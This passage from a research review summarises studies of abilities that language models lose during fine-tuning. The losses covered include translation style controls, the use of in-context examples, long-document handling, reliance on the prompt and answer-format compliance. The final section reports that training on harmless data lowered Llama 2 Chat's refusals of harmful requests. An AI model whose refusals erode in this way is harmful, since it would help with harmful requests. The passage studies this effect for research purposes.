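The ratio r is the amount by which the step increased the layer's distance from its starting point, divided by the new distance. If the distance grew from 0.9 to 1.0, r is 0.1. With λ = 1, the layer goes back to a distance of 0.9, and with λ = 5, the value Scholz and colleagues used, it goes back to 0.5.

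SPD kept the Spanish control average at 53.3, preventing just over half of the loss, and helped with all three controls. On Arabic it reached 39.7 and prevented a little over a quarter of the loss. It needs no examples of the controls, so it could in principle also protect abilities that nobody has thought to test. SPD's COMET score was 0.2 points below that of standard fine-tuning, but learning less probably doesn't explain why it forgot less. The method that leaves out surprising tokens learned even less, with a COMET score of 86.5, and forgot just as much as standard fine-tuning.

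SPD may also protect general abilities nearly as well as EWC. Its general average is five points lower, but without DROP, on which it scored 27.1, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points (64.9 for SPD and 65.5 for EWC). DROP scores ranged from 25 to 66 across the Spanish runs, varying far more than scores on any other benchmark, so DROP strongly affects how the methods rank.

**Mixing in examples of the controls.** The team added 1,600 control examples, half requesting a tone and half a gender, and 800 general examples to the million translations. The model then did better than the original on Spanish formality (95.1) and Spanish gender (78.4). Length, for which there were no examples, stayed at 27.5, so the three scores averaged only 67.0. Training on one control didn't improve another either. A model whose control examples covered only gender scored 53.7 on formality, slightly below standard fine-tuning.

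Even this success depended on the wording of the prompt. In the first version, the training examples used the same prompt as the test: "Translate the following sentence into Spanish while maintaining a formal tone." In another, they used "Translate the following text into Spanish. Use the formal form of address." The two prompts ask for essentially the same thing, but the control average fell to 33.7 when the model was trained on the second and tested on the first. So the model had mostly learned to react to a particular phrase. The Arabic run was a partial exception. Reworded examples raised the gender score for translations into German to 37.3, compared with 8.5 after standard fine-tuning, though they didn't help with Arabic itself.

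### Why the controls are hard to protect

EWC might have protected the wrong parameters because Scholz and colleagues estimated importance from general instructions. To check this, they estimated it from the 1,600 control examples instead. The control average was still only 34.8, and the general average dropped to 58.1. Importance was also spread across the layers in nearly the same way for both kinds of data, although very different sets of parameters could produce the same totals per layer.

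The team suggests that translation examples produce only small gradients for the parameters behind mathematics and coding, so a mild penalty is enough to hold those in place. Tone, gender and length are properties of translations, so translation training keeps pushing the parameters that control them, and the penalty is too weak to hold them in place. The team calls this a hypothesis because they didn't measure how far individual parameters moved.

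A stronger penalty would be a useful test. The EWC models had the same COMET score as the model with standard fine-tuning, so the penalty had not reduced translation quality, but the paper reports no λ above 1,000 for the 8B model. If a larger λ preserved the controls and lowered COMET only slightly, the original penalty was too weak. If translation quality collapsed first, that would support the team's explanation. The team also took its settings from the screening of the 1B model, which ranked them by COMET and general benchmarks, and then adjusted them only slightly. Other settings of the same methods might protect the controls better.

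The format of the training prompts may also have contributed, as it may have for Stap's models. In training, the model saw an instruction to translate a million times, and the right response was always a plain translation. The test prompts begin in almost the same way and then add a request, so the model may have learned to respond to the familiar part and ignore the rest. This would explain why the Spanish run also lowered the formality score for German from 94.0 to 58.8 and the gender score from 57.0 to 9.2, even though its training data contained no German. COMET between German and English barely changed. It would also explain why reworded control examples helped so little. Both explanations could be true, since a tendency to ignore requests has to be stored in some parameters.

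The study tested the controls on only one of its two models, both from the Llama 3 family. Every main run used a million translation examples, and the paper gives scores only for the finished models, so it is unclear whether the controls disappeared after 10,000 examples or 900,000. The study also didn't test on-policy training, which often causes less forgetting.

### Broader tests of the same abilities

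Besides formality, gender and length, users may ask for dates in a certain format, a company's own terms, or a web page translated with its code intact. Two newer benchmarks test many such requests, but they compare different finished models rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning.

Unbabel's *Tower+* paper (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced IF-MT, a test in which each text comes with two to four instructions that a reader can check, such as converting a currency format or following a glossary. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores how well the output follows them from 1 to 6, and COMET separately scores the translation. From English to Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5.81 for following instructions, while three models specialised in translation scored between 1.52 and 3.14. Two of these, ALMA-R and GemmaX, could translate only after the team removed the instructions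 from the prompt, so their low scores reflect requests they were never given. Failing to translate when the prompt contains instructions is more basic than ignoring them, and it fits the idea that training can tie a model to one prompt format.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, cover seven languages with 7,344 items. Some requests are pass-or-fail, such as using a required term or keeping a data file readable, and others, such as tone, get a grade between 0 and 1. The score for an item is

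score = product of the pass-or-fail results × average of the grades

One failed check therefore brings the whole item to zero, however good the tone. The benchmark does not test length.

The IFMTBench results help show whether a general test can replace a translation test. Across all 15 models, rankings on IFEval and IFMTBench had a correlation of 0.92, but much of this comes from small models doing badly on everything. Among the best eight, the correlation was 0.65, though that figure is very uncertain with so few models. Scholz and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they followed one model through training and saw the two kinds of score diverge.

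Results on IFMTBench also show that a model can specialise in translation and still follow requests. Tencent's Hy-MT2 7B scored 83.1 overall, ahead of Google's much larger general model Gemma 4 31B at 79.6, although Gemma was well ahead on IFEval. *Hy-MT2* (2026) attributes such results to training aimed at instructions about translation. Tencent also built the benchmark, which may favour its own model. *Bridging the Terminology Gap* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its translation model for international companies scored 95.0 on changes of style, compared with 98.8 for the model it started from, and 55.2 on users' own terms, compared with 56.2.

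These models show that the loss is avoidable, but Scholz and colleagues leave open how varied the training requests must be for a model to follow wordings it has never seen. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce training data with such requests in bulk. The method takes an existing translation, finds rules about terms, format or tone that the translation already satisfies, and adds those rules to the prompt. It produced 1.97 million examples, compared with 1,600 control examples in the Spanish and Arabic runs.

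## Do fine-tuned models still make use of examples and long documents in the prompt?

Fine-tuned models often gain less from examples in the prompt than the original model did, and some translate better without examples. Training on prompts that contain examples removes most of this harm, but the model may still benefit little from them. Fine-tuning on short texts seems to leave a model able to use long documents, although the main studies compared finished models instead of testing one model before and after fine-tuning. Instruction tuning can make a model rely less on a passage in the prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.

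### When examples make translations worse

Stap and colleagues tested technical translation only with five examples in the prompt, so they couldn't separate a model's use of the examples from its general skill. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* (Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) had compared scores with and without examples. The team used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate between English and Dutch, French, German, Portuguese and Russian. The training set had 250,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, and the training prompts contained no examples. The test prompts had either no examples or five picked at random from texts of the same kind as the test.

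The team also trained versions of both models on prompts with zero to five random examples. The table gives COMET scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) for the 7B models, first with no examples in the test prompt and then with five.

| Test | Trained without examples | Trained with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Law, German to English | 84.11 → 82.67 | 84.26 → 84.43 |
| Law, English to German | 80.83 → 79.35 | 81.55 → 81.64 |
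| Medicine, German to English | 83.54 → 83.03 | 83.73 → 83.77 |
| Chat, English to Portuguese | 89.54 → 88.70 | 89.64 → 89.98 |
| Chat, English to German | 82.56 → 82.70 | 83.54 → 84.01 |

On legal text, adding five examples to the prompt lowered the score of the model trained without examples by about 1.5 points. For the model trained with examples, adding them raised the score, but only by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

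The model may handle most prompts with examples normally, with much of the loss coming from a few complete failures. Alves and colleagues counted the sentences that a model translated well without examples (above 30 BLEU) but unusably with them (below 3). The rate for the 7B model on legal text was 2.7%, and training with examples cut it to 0.05%. In one case, the model correctly translated a sentence about racist abuse into Portuguese without examples, but with them it wrote that schools in Turkmenistan had extended their holidays. Copying text from the prompt was a common failure. If each failure lowers the score by about 50 COMET points, a rate of 2.7% lowers the average by 1.35 points, nearly the whole loss on legal text.

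A smaller gain from examples isn't always a sign of forgetting. On general text, five examples raised the original 7B model's English-German score from 71.56 to 82.74, probably in part because they showed it which language to write in. The fine-tuned model no longer needed to be shown the task. It scored 83.63 without examples and 83.44 with five, which was still higher than the original model's five-shot score.

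Specialised text is a better test, since examples can supply terms the model doesn't know. The model trained with examples left the German abbreviation *GVO* (genetically modified organisms) untranslated without examples in the prompt, but wrote "GMOs" with them. The legal and medical results show that the fine-tuned model handles examples badly, but the paper gives the original model's scores only for general text, so it's unclear how much better the original was.

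The effect was weaker in the 13B model. It lost only 0.16 points with five examples when translating legal text from German to English, and it gained 0.72 when translating chats from English to French.

### Choosing the examples for training

The examples in Alves's training prompts were random, so they were seldom relevant to the sentence to be translated. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes a difference. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. Each language had one general and one specialised test set, which made 32 combinations of model, language and test set. The test prompts ranged from ones with five unrelated examples to ones in which one example was a paraphrase of the test sentence, along with the correct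 translation.

After ordinary fine-tuning without examples, the models did worse than the original models when the prompt contained a closely related example, so they had lost some of their ability to use such examples. Fine-tuning with random examples made this loss worse. In almost all 32 combinations, the score hardly rose as the examples became more similar to the test sentence, and with close matches it was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

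This qualifies Alves's remedy, since a model can learn to tolerate examples without learning to use them. If the examples in the training prompts are never relevant, the model can ignore them without doing any worse in training. The team tracked how much the model used the examples with a score that compares its output with the translations in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose source sentence resembles the test sentence. The score fell steadily during training with random examples.

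Models trained with the most similar examples in every prompt did well when the test prompt contained a close match but were weaker when it didn't. They were also more likely to copy translations from the prompt. To measure copying, the team paired the translations in the prompt with the wrong source sentences and checked whether the output resembled a translation unrelated to the test sentence.

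Malu and colleagues therefore mixed the two approaches. Some training prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. The mixture also worked well for writing database queries and turning spoken-style requests into structured commands.

The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because it sometimes adds a paraphrase of the training sentence with the correct answer, as the closest test prompts do. Its lead on close matches may partly reflect practice on prompts where copying the answer is enough. A better test of adaptation would use examples that share terms or style with the test sentence but don't contain its translation.

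### Format specialisation

Fine-tuned models sometimes ignore the examples in a prompt altogether and give the kind of answer they learned in training. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) calls this format specialisation, where "format" means features that the training answers share, such as their language, length and style.

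They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must answer "True" if the first sentence implies the second and "False" if not. During training, they tested the model on quiz questions from another dataset, TriviaQA, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its quiz answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for a German translation were "True" or "False". The fine-tuned model also answered "True" when asked to summarize a news report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix.

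The team repeated the experiment, this time training on English-French translation. The table shows results with four examples in the prompt, for ordinary fine-tuning and for ProMoT, the method they propose. The tests are scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Original | RTE | RTE, ProMoT | French | French, ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (exact answers) | 19.02 | 0.11 | 18.66 | 3.15 | 15.20 |
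| English to German (BLEU) | 8.83 | 0.00 | 3.69 | 0.18 | 15.55 |
| CB, which resembles RTE (accuracy) | 51.79 | 82.14 | 67.86 | 32.14 | 57.14 |
| XSum, summaries (word overlap) | 2.35 | 0.00 | 7.01 | 1.86 | 0.65 |

Training on translation into French nearly eliminated translation into German, although the tasks are similar, probably because the model answered in French. Training on RTE improved the score on CB, which uses the same answer format. Because of this gain, the average over all eight tests fell only from 18.75 to 16.56, even though six of the eight scores dropped to almost zero.

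To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the RTE answers. The shuffled data can teach a model to answer "True" or "False", but not which is right. At the start of training, the gradients from the real and shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (unrelated directions give 0). By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The model was learning mostly the format at first and the task later, so stopping early would not have protected its other abilities.

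ProMoT takes advantage of this order by first freezing the model and training a soft prompt, a short series of trainable number lists placed before the input. The soft prompt is too small to learn the whole task but can learn the format. The team then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it in place. They remove the soft prompt for other tasks, which also removes much of the learned format. On RTE itself, ProMoT scored 92.78, slightly above the 92.06 of ordinary fine-tuning.

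Adding an RTE example to every training prompt did not help here, as the fine-tuned model still scored only 0.03 on TriviaQA with one example in the prompt. The added examples also end in "True" or "False", so they don't train the model to vary its format. Alves and colleagues trained and tested on translation, where the format stays the same, so their remedy may teach a model to use examples within the training task but not in other tasks.

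### How attention changes in a simplified model

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) used a mathematical model of attention to work out how this loss can arise. Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one place in the prompt to another. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, using a separate weight matrix for each. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the other tokens, and the better a token's key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the result. The query and key matrices therefore determine how much each token counts, and the value matrix determines what information it contributes.

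Lee and colleagues study a single attention layer without softmax, the step that normally turns the matches into proportions. Instead of text, the prompt contains lists of numbers. Each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, and its answer is

y = θ·x + noise

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The weights θ define the task. For instance, each task might be a different city with its own weights, where the inputs are facts about a house and the answer is its price relative to the average.

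**Pretraining.** The layer gets prompts from many tasks, each with several solved examples and a new input *x*. Across tasks the weights average zero, so only the examples reveal the current task. The best parameters then lead to the following prediction from *n* examples, if the inputs vary equally in all directions:

prediction = a × [y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)] ÷ (n + 1)

The constant *a* is somewhat below 1. The query and key matrices compute xᵢ·x, which gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input. The value matrix supplies the answers yᵢ. The prediction comes close to the right answer when there are enough examples, and is always zero when there are none.

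**Fine-tuning all the matrices.** Now the layer trains on a single task, with weights θ₀ and no examples in the prompt. One set of parameters that solves this perfectly gives

prediction = [θ₀·x + (θ₀·x₁ + y₁/w) + … + (θ₀·xₙ + yₙ/w)] ÷ (n + 1)

where *w* is any positive number. With no examples this reduces to θ₀·x, the right answer. But the comparison xᵢ·x has disappeared, so every item in the prompt counts equally. If the prompt has 20 solved examples, the layer estimates the price of all 21 houses and mixes the estimates together, and the house in question makes up only 1/21 of the result. The loss doesn't penalise this, because no training prompt contains examples.

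**Fine-tuning only the value matrix.** If the query and key matrices stay frozen, the comparison survives. The layer then predicts

prediction = sum of (xᵢ·x) × (θ₀·xᵢ/(d + 4) + c × yᵢ) ÷ (n + 1)

The sum includes the new input, with its unknown answer set to zero, and *c* is a constant. The layer now adds some information about the target task to what it extracts from each item, but it still weights the items by similarity.

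The paper's formulas give the errors below for inputs of five numbers and prompts with 20 examples. The lowest possible error is 0.10, which is the noise, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.10. The opposite task reverses the sign of every weight in θ₀.

| Model | Target task, no examples | Target task, 20 examples | Opposite task, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
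| All matrices fine-tuned | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| Only the value matrix fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Value-only training gives up some accuracy when the prompt has no examples, but it keeps nearly all of the benefit of adding them. After full fine-tuning, examples reduce accuracy even on the task the model was trained for. Alves and colleagues saw a similar effect on legal text.

The analysis also covers training the value matrix of the otherwise frozen layer on the target task, both with and without examples in the prompt. The layer then gets better at using examples on that task but can get worse at using them on others, and the loss grows the more the other task differs from the target. Alves and colleagues tested only translation, so they could not have seen this loss.

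These results describe a one-layer model whose parameters fully minimise the loss. The team also trained small attention models, and their errors were close to the predicted ones. A real language model has many layers, and its fine-tuning usually stops long before the original comparisons have vanished.

### The check on a real language model

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The training answers included reasoning written by another model. They attached LoRA matrices either to the query, key and value matrices together or to only one of the three. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

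| LoRA applied to | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, 7-shot | Science, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Query only | 66.1 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Value only, also trained with examples | 69.6 | 68.4 | 65.3 |

Seven examples in the prompt raised the humanities score by 6.5 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 3.2 points after fine-tuning all three matrices. Value-only training reduced that drop to about 2.5 points. In the last row, the 7-shot science score fell by 6.5 points, which fits the prediction that practice with examples on one subject can harm others.

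The results for the query and key matrices fit the theory less well. Training only one of these should damage the comparison between examples, yet both models kept a higher 7-shot humanities score than the value-only model. They also learned less, gaining under three points when tested without examples, so they may have changed less overall. All of the differences are uncertain because the test had only 1,000 questions across four subject groups. With about 250 questions per group, each score has a standard error of nearly three points from chance alone, and the paper's reported errors cover only variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

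### Measuring attention instead of behaviour

If models use examples through attention, an engineer might monitor attention during training to see whether the ability survives. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested how well this works in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model four examples with correct answers, then the same examples with the answers shuffled, and measured how much the attention pattern changed. On this measure, which runs from 0 to about 1.414, the original model scored 0.516. To measure behaviour, they subtracted the model's accuracy with shuffled answers from its accuracy with correct ones.

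One run rewarded the model for large changes in attention during 5,000 steps of instruction tuning. The attention measure rose to 1.413, almost its maximum. But on a question-answering test, correct examples were no more useful than shuffled ones (the difference was −0.010), and accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.371 near the start of training to 0.279. The model's attention became more concentrated, but on the wrong tokens. The most attended token was the answer to an example 58% of the time in the original model, and only 26% of the time after training.

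So a high attention score does not guarantee that a model uses examples well. But the question-answering test is poor evidence that the model with the attention reward used them worse than the others, since the difference was close to zero in all the fine-tuned models. He and Hu also used a more sensitive test, in which the two possible answers are arbitrary labels and only the examples show which label goes with which class. On that test, the difference was 0.306 for the original model and 0.352 for the model with the attention reward, the largest of all.

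The runs without the reward may be more informative about ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning barely changed the attention measure, from 0.516 to 0.500, but reduced the difference on the label test from 0.306 to 0.188. If this drop is real, someone monitoring only the attention measure would have missed it. When He and Hu froze the attention matrices and trained the rest of the model, the difference fell only to 0.302, which is consistent with changes to attention causing the loss. The confidence intervals of these results overlap, and most come from single runs on one model, so they don't establish which part of the model causes the loss.

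### Short training examples and long documents

Developers usually train a model to handle long documents late in pretraining. Instruction tuning comes afterwards, mostly on short conversations, and could weaken that ability. As a precaution, Meta added computer-generated long examples when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that their own model did not need such examples.

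The model, ProLong, has 8 billion parameters. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens of text in pieces of up to 512,000 tokens, the length of several novels. They then fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of conversations that average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100. In other runs, they replaced part of this data with long examples, made by having another model write questions about long documents or summarize books. The tests included finding an item in a long list, answering questions about long texts, and learning from many examples. Half of the tests used inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and the other half used 512,000.

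| Share of long examples (by tokens) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

Short conversations alone gave the best average. The drop at 50% long examples is large, but the smaller differences may be noise. For example, the run with 10% did better than the run with none at finding items in a list (70.3 against 65.7), but worse at answering questions (41.7 against 49.7). These generated examples didn't help, even when a stronger model wrote them, but long examples of better quality might.

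The experiment compares fine-tuned models only with one another, not with ProLong before fine-tuning, so the short conversations could have weakened its ability somewhat without the table showing it. Any loss can't have been severe, since the finished model averaged 49.4 on tests with inputs of 128,000 tokens, compared with 46.5 for the 8B version of Llama 3.1. An exploratory experiment in *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) also suggests that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't cause a severe loss. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and the Tülu 3 instructions produced a model almost level with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

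Gao and colleagues offer two reasons why their result may differ from other teams' experience. Some earlier models may have had too little training on long documents, and the long examples in fine-tuning made up for it. Meta also used a much larger instruction dataset, and a large amount of short data might damage the ability to use long documents even though ProLong's one billion tokens did not. The amount of short data is therefore a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but the team did not test it. Testing it would require fine-tuning the same model on increasing amounts of short data and evaluating it on long documents at each stage.

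Stap and colleagues found that fine-tuned models got worse at translating pronouns that depend on earlier sentences, but their passages averaged about ten sentences, far shorter than ProLong's documents, so this is not a direct counterexample. A model may be able to find a fact in a book and still fail to use the previous sentence when it translates, because it was trained on single sentences and never needed to.

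### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A model can also read a document correctly and still answer from memory. For instance, a user may supply a recent article that names a company's new director, and the model may still give the old director's name, which it learned in pretraining. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (*Context-Parametric Inversion*, 2025) tested how instruction tuning affects a model's answers when the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Reliance on the prompt rose at first, as expected, but began to fall early in the tuning, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve.

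Goyal and colleagues found that the decline remained when the training and test data had no facts in common, so it was not due to the model memorising the facts in the test. They also trained a model on only those examples from Alpaca, a well-known instruction dataset, that have a passage in the prompt. The model's reliance on the prompt still fell, so a shortage of such examples was not the only cause.

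Goyal and colleagues instead attribute the decline to examples whose passage repeats facts already stored in the model. Early in training, the loss is highest on examples that the model can answer only from the passage, and training on these shifts its attention towards the prompt. Once the model has learned them, training can lower the loss further on the other examples by increasing the use of stored facts, which shifts attention away from the prompt again. Adding training examples with altered facts helped only on tasks of the same type. For instance, question-answering examples with swapped names improved only question answering.

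Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found a related loss that appears when the prompt uses the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. This suggests that the model learns to treat text in the user's turn as less important. A likely reason, given in an earlier version of the study, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), is that few of the answers in three instruction datasets depended much on information in the prompt. When the team added a special marker to the training prompts whose answers did depend on that information, the model learned to pay more attention to the prompt whenever the marker was present.

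In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained on examples with supporting text attend to such text more and depend less on stored knowledge. This is compatible with the decline Goyal and colleagues observed in their Alpaca run. A model trained with supporting text may rely on the prompt more than one trained without it, and still rely on it less at the end of training than near the beginning.

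As one remedy, Goyal and colleagues tried the reverse of value-only training, updating only the query and key matrices because the value matrices can store new facts that compete with the prompt. This increased reliance on the prompt in some tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks. Lee, Sohn and Lee froze the query and key matrices to preserve the comparison between examples. The two findings are compatible because learning a task from examples and accepting a fact from a passage are different abilities, and protecting one may not protect the other.

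## What is lost when the training data is not translation?

Models trained on mathematics, grammar or general instructions also lose abilities that the training data doesn't cover. The clearest losses are in following instructions, as when a model ignores a requested format or performs the trained task whatever the user asks for. Harmless training data can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, although results on current models are mixed. The evidence that fine-tuning removes knowledge is weaker and comes mainly from older models.

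### Worked solutions instead of a letter

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on 50,000 examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a dataset of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions written by Llama 3.1 405B. The solutions use a typesetting command to put the final answer in a box. Each run was one epoch of full fine-tuning, or 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16.

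The team then gave the models all 14,042 test questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and told them to answer with only A, B, C or D. They counted any answer longer than 200 characters as a worked solution. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Worked solutions | Broke the format | Probability that the first token is a letter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
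| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.0% → 75.6% | 20.5% → 99.9% | 0.954 → 0.201 | 54.5% → 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.8% → 36.6% | 11.4% → 63.7% | 0.981 → 0.399 | 69.4% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1% → 50.1% | 59.9% → 88.1% | 0.962 → 0.371 | 55.4% → 52.2% |

Even before training, Llama 3.2 3B often broke the format, but its answers nearly always began with a letter, so it must have added something after the letter. After training, 67.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers contained the box command, although most of MMLU's 57 subjects are unrelated to mathematics.

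Accuracy fell much less than format compliance. Even the 6.6-point drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because the scoring program had to extract the answer letter from a long solution. When the team compared the probabilities of the answer options instead, the model's score fell only from 60.1% to 58.9%.

Ren and colleagues call this kind of loss erosion. They look at how one training update changes the model's confidence in an old answer:

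Δ = log p(old answer) after the update − log p(old answer) before it

If Δ is negative, the update did some damage. In erosion, many updates each have a slightly negative Δ. The training solutions open with phrases such as "To solve this", and each one makes such an opening a little more likely after any question, which leaves less probability for an answer that is just a letter. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a relative reduction of only 0.05% per step is enough to lower the probability of a letter from 0.954 to 0.201 over the run.

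The alternative is what the team calls collision, in which a few updates do most of the damage because the training answer contradicts something the model was sure of. They detect such conflicts with a quantity they call energy:

E = 1 − 2 × p(training token) + sum of p² over all tokens

The energy E is close to 0 when the model already expects the training token, and close to 2 when it is almost certain of a different one. One set of runs left out every token with E above 1.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B still broke the format in 99.7% of its answers, so extreme conflicts can't have been the main cause for that model. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rate fell from 88.1% to 70.2%, so extreme conflicts may explain part of its decline.

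Changing the labels in the training prompts had a larger effect on two of the models. When the team trained with "Problem:" and "Result:" but tested with "Question:" and "Answer:", Qwen3-4B broke the format in 31.5% of its answers instead of 63.7%, and it learned the mathematics just as well. When tested with the labels used in training, it broke the format 94.9% of the time. The new habit therefore depended partly on how the prompt looked, much like the format specialisation that Wang and colleagues found in mT5. New labels hardly helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, which still broke the format in 99.5% of its answers. The small changes were not tracked in any of these runs, so erosion fits the results, but nobody has yet observed it accumulating over a whole run.

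### Tagging instructions instead of following them

In the mathematics runs, the models at least still answered the question, but *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that stopped doing so. The Google DeepMind team trained Gemma 3 4B to label each word of a sentence with one of 17 parts of speech, so that "The dog barks" becomes determiner, noun, verb. They checked for forgetting with Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that the model has to answer from memory.

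Full fine-tuning used only 16 to 256 examples. At a learning rate of 0.001, tagging accuracy rose with the number of examples, but the score on Natural Questions collapsed within a few steps. In a run with 64 examples, it reached zero. When given instructions for other tasks, the model tagged the words of the instructions. At half the learning rate, it learned tagging less well and still forgot a great deal. At a tenth of the original rate, it avoided severe forgetting but failed to learn the task.

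A model can also forget without learning the new task well. A harder grammar task required Gemma to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. Gemma memorised the training examples and lost its general abilities just as quickly, but it got only about 20% of the test right after training on 1,024 examples.

A model fine-tuned using LoRA with a rank of 4 learned tagging from 64 examples, and its Natural Questions score remained stable. With 512 examples or more, that score declined. The run with the best tagging accuracy used 8,192 examples, and its Natural Questions score fell substantially. That run lasted 6,000 steps and the decline began after about 400, so the extra steps may matter as much as the extra examples.

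Fine-tuning wasn't really needed for this task. Without it, Gemma tagged 83.5% of words correctly with one example in the prompt and 89.4% with 128. At 64 examples, prompting was the most accurate of the three methods.

The collapse is probably an extreme case. Each curve comes from a single run, and the learning rate of 0.001 is a hundred times the one Ren and colleagues used. Bohnet and colleagues chose it because it is a common default in training software, so an inexperienced user could easily run into the same problem. The zero on Natural Questions is also weak evidence of what the model knew, since a model that responds to "Who wrote Hamlet?" with a list of word classes scores zero whether or not it knows the answer.

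### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) did an early study of forgetting across several rounds of fine-tuning, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained models to simplify text, then to reply with empathy, ask questions, write explanations and finally write headlines, using 100,000 examples and three epochs. The models included LLaMA, Alpaca (a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 general instructions) and BLOOMZ (a multilingual instruction-tuned model). The table shows accuracy in per cent before training on the first task and after training on the last.

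| Model | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models forget more, but they suggest that the models' different starting scores may explain the result. They measured forgetting as the relative drop from the original score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, this drop rose from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ model to 18.4% for the largest they tested. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. The smallest model started only 2.2 points above that, so its score had little room to fall. The largest started 8.1 points above it and lost 7.5. Both ended at or near the guessing level.

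Kalajdzievski accepted the finding and attributed it to larger models learning the new data better, but tested only one size of model. Later results don't support a simple rule about model size. Stap and colleagues saw the same trends in models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and in the mathematics runs the smallest model drifted the most. Li, Ding and colleagues, in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024), linked forgetting to the flatness of the loss around the model's parameters, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. In their experiments, a training method designed to find flat regions reduced forgetting on three fine-tuning datasets.

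Luo and colleagues also suggested that general instruction tuning protects a model during later fine-tuning. Alpaca kept about a third of its lead over guessing on MMLU, while LLaMA lost all of it. In the other pair they compared, BLOOMZ ended at 25.6% and BLOOM, its version without instruction tuning, at 24.8%, both too close to guessing to show a difference. Mixing 10,000 of Alpaca's general instructions into the training data helped LLaMA somewhat. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30% with them and to 26.8% without them.

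### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's trained refusal of harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Kalajdzievski gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful instructions picked at random from a standard test set and checked the answers by hand. The original model refused 32. After LoRA training on news articles it refused 24, and after training on OpenOrca, a set of general instructions with answers, it refused 16. The instruction data may have weakened refusal more because it trains the model to follow instructions.

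Fifty requests is a small sample. The news model accepted 8 of the 32 requests that the original model had refused, or 25%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 43%. The direction of the change is more certain, since neither fine-tuned model refused any request that the original had accepted.

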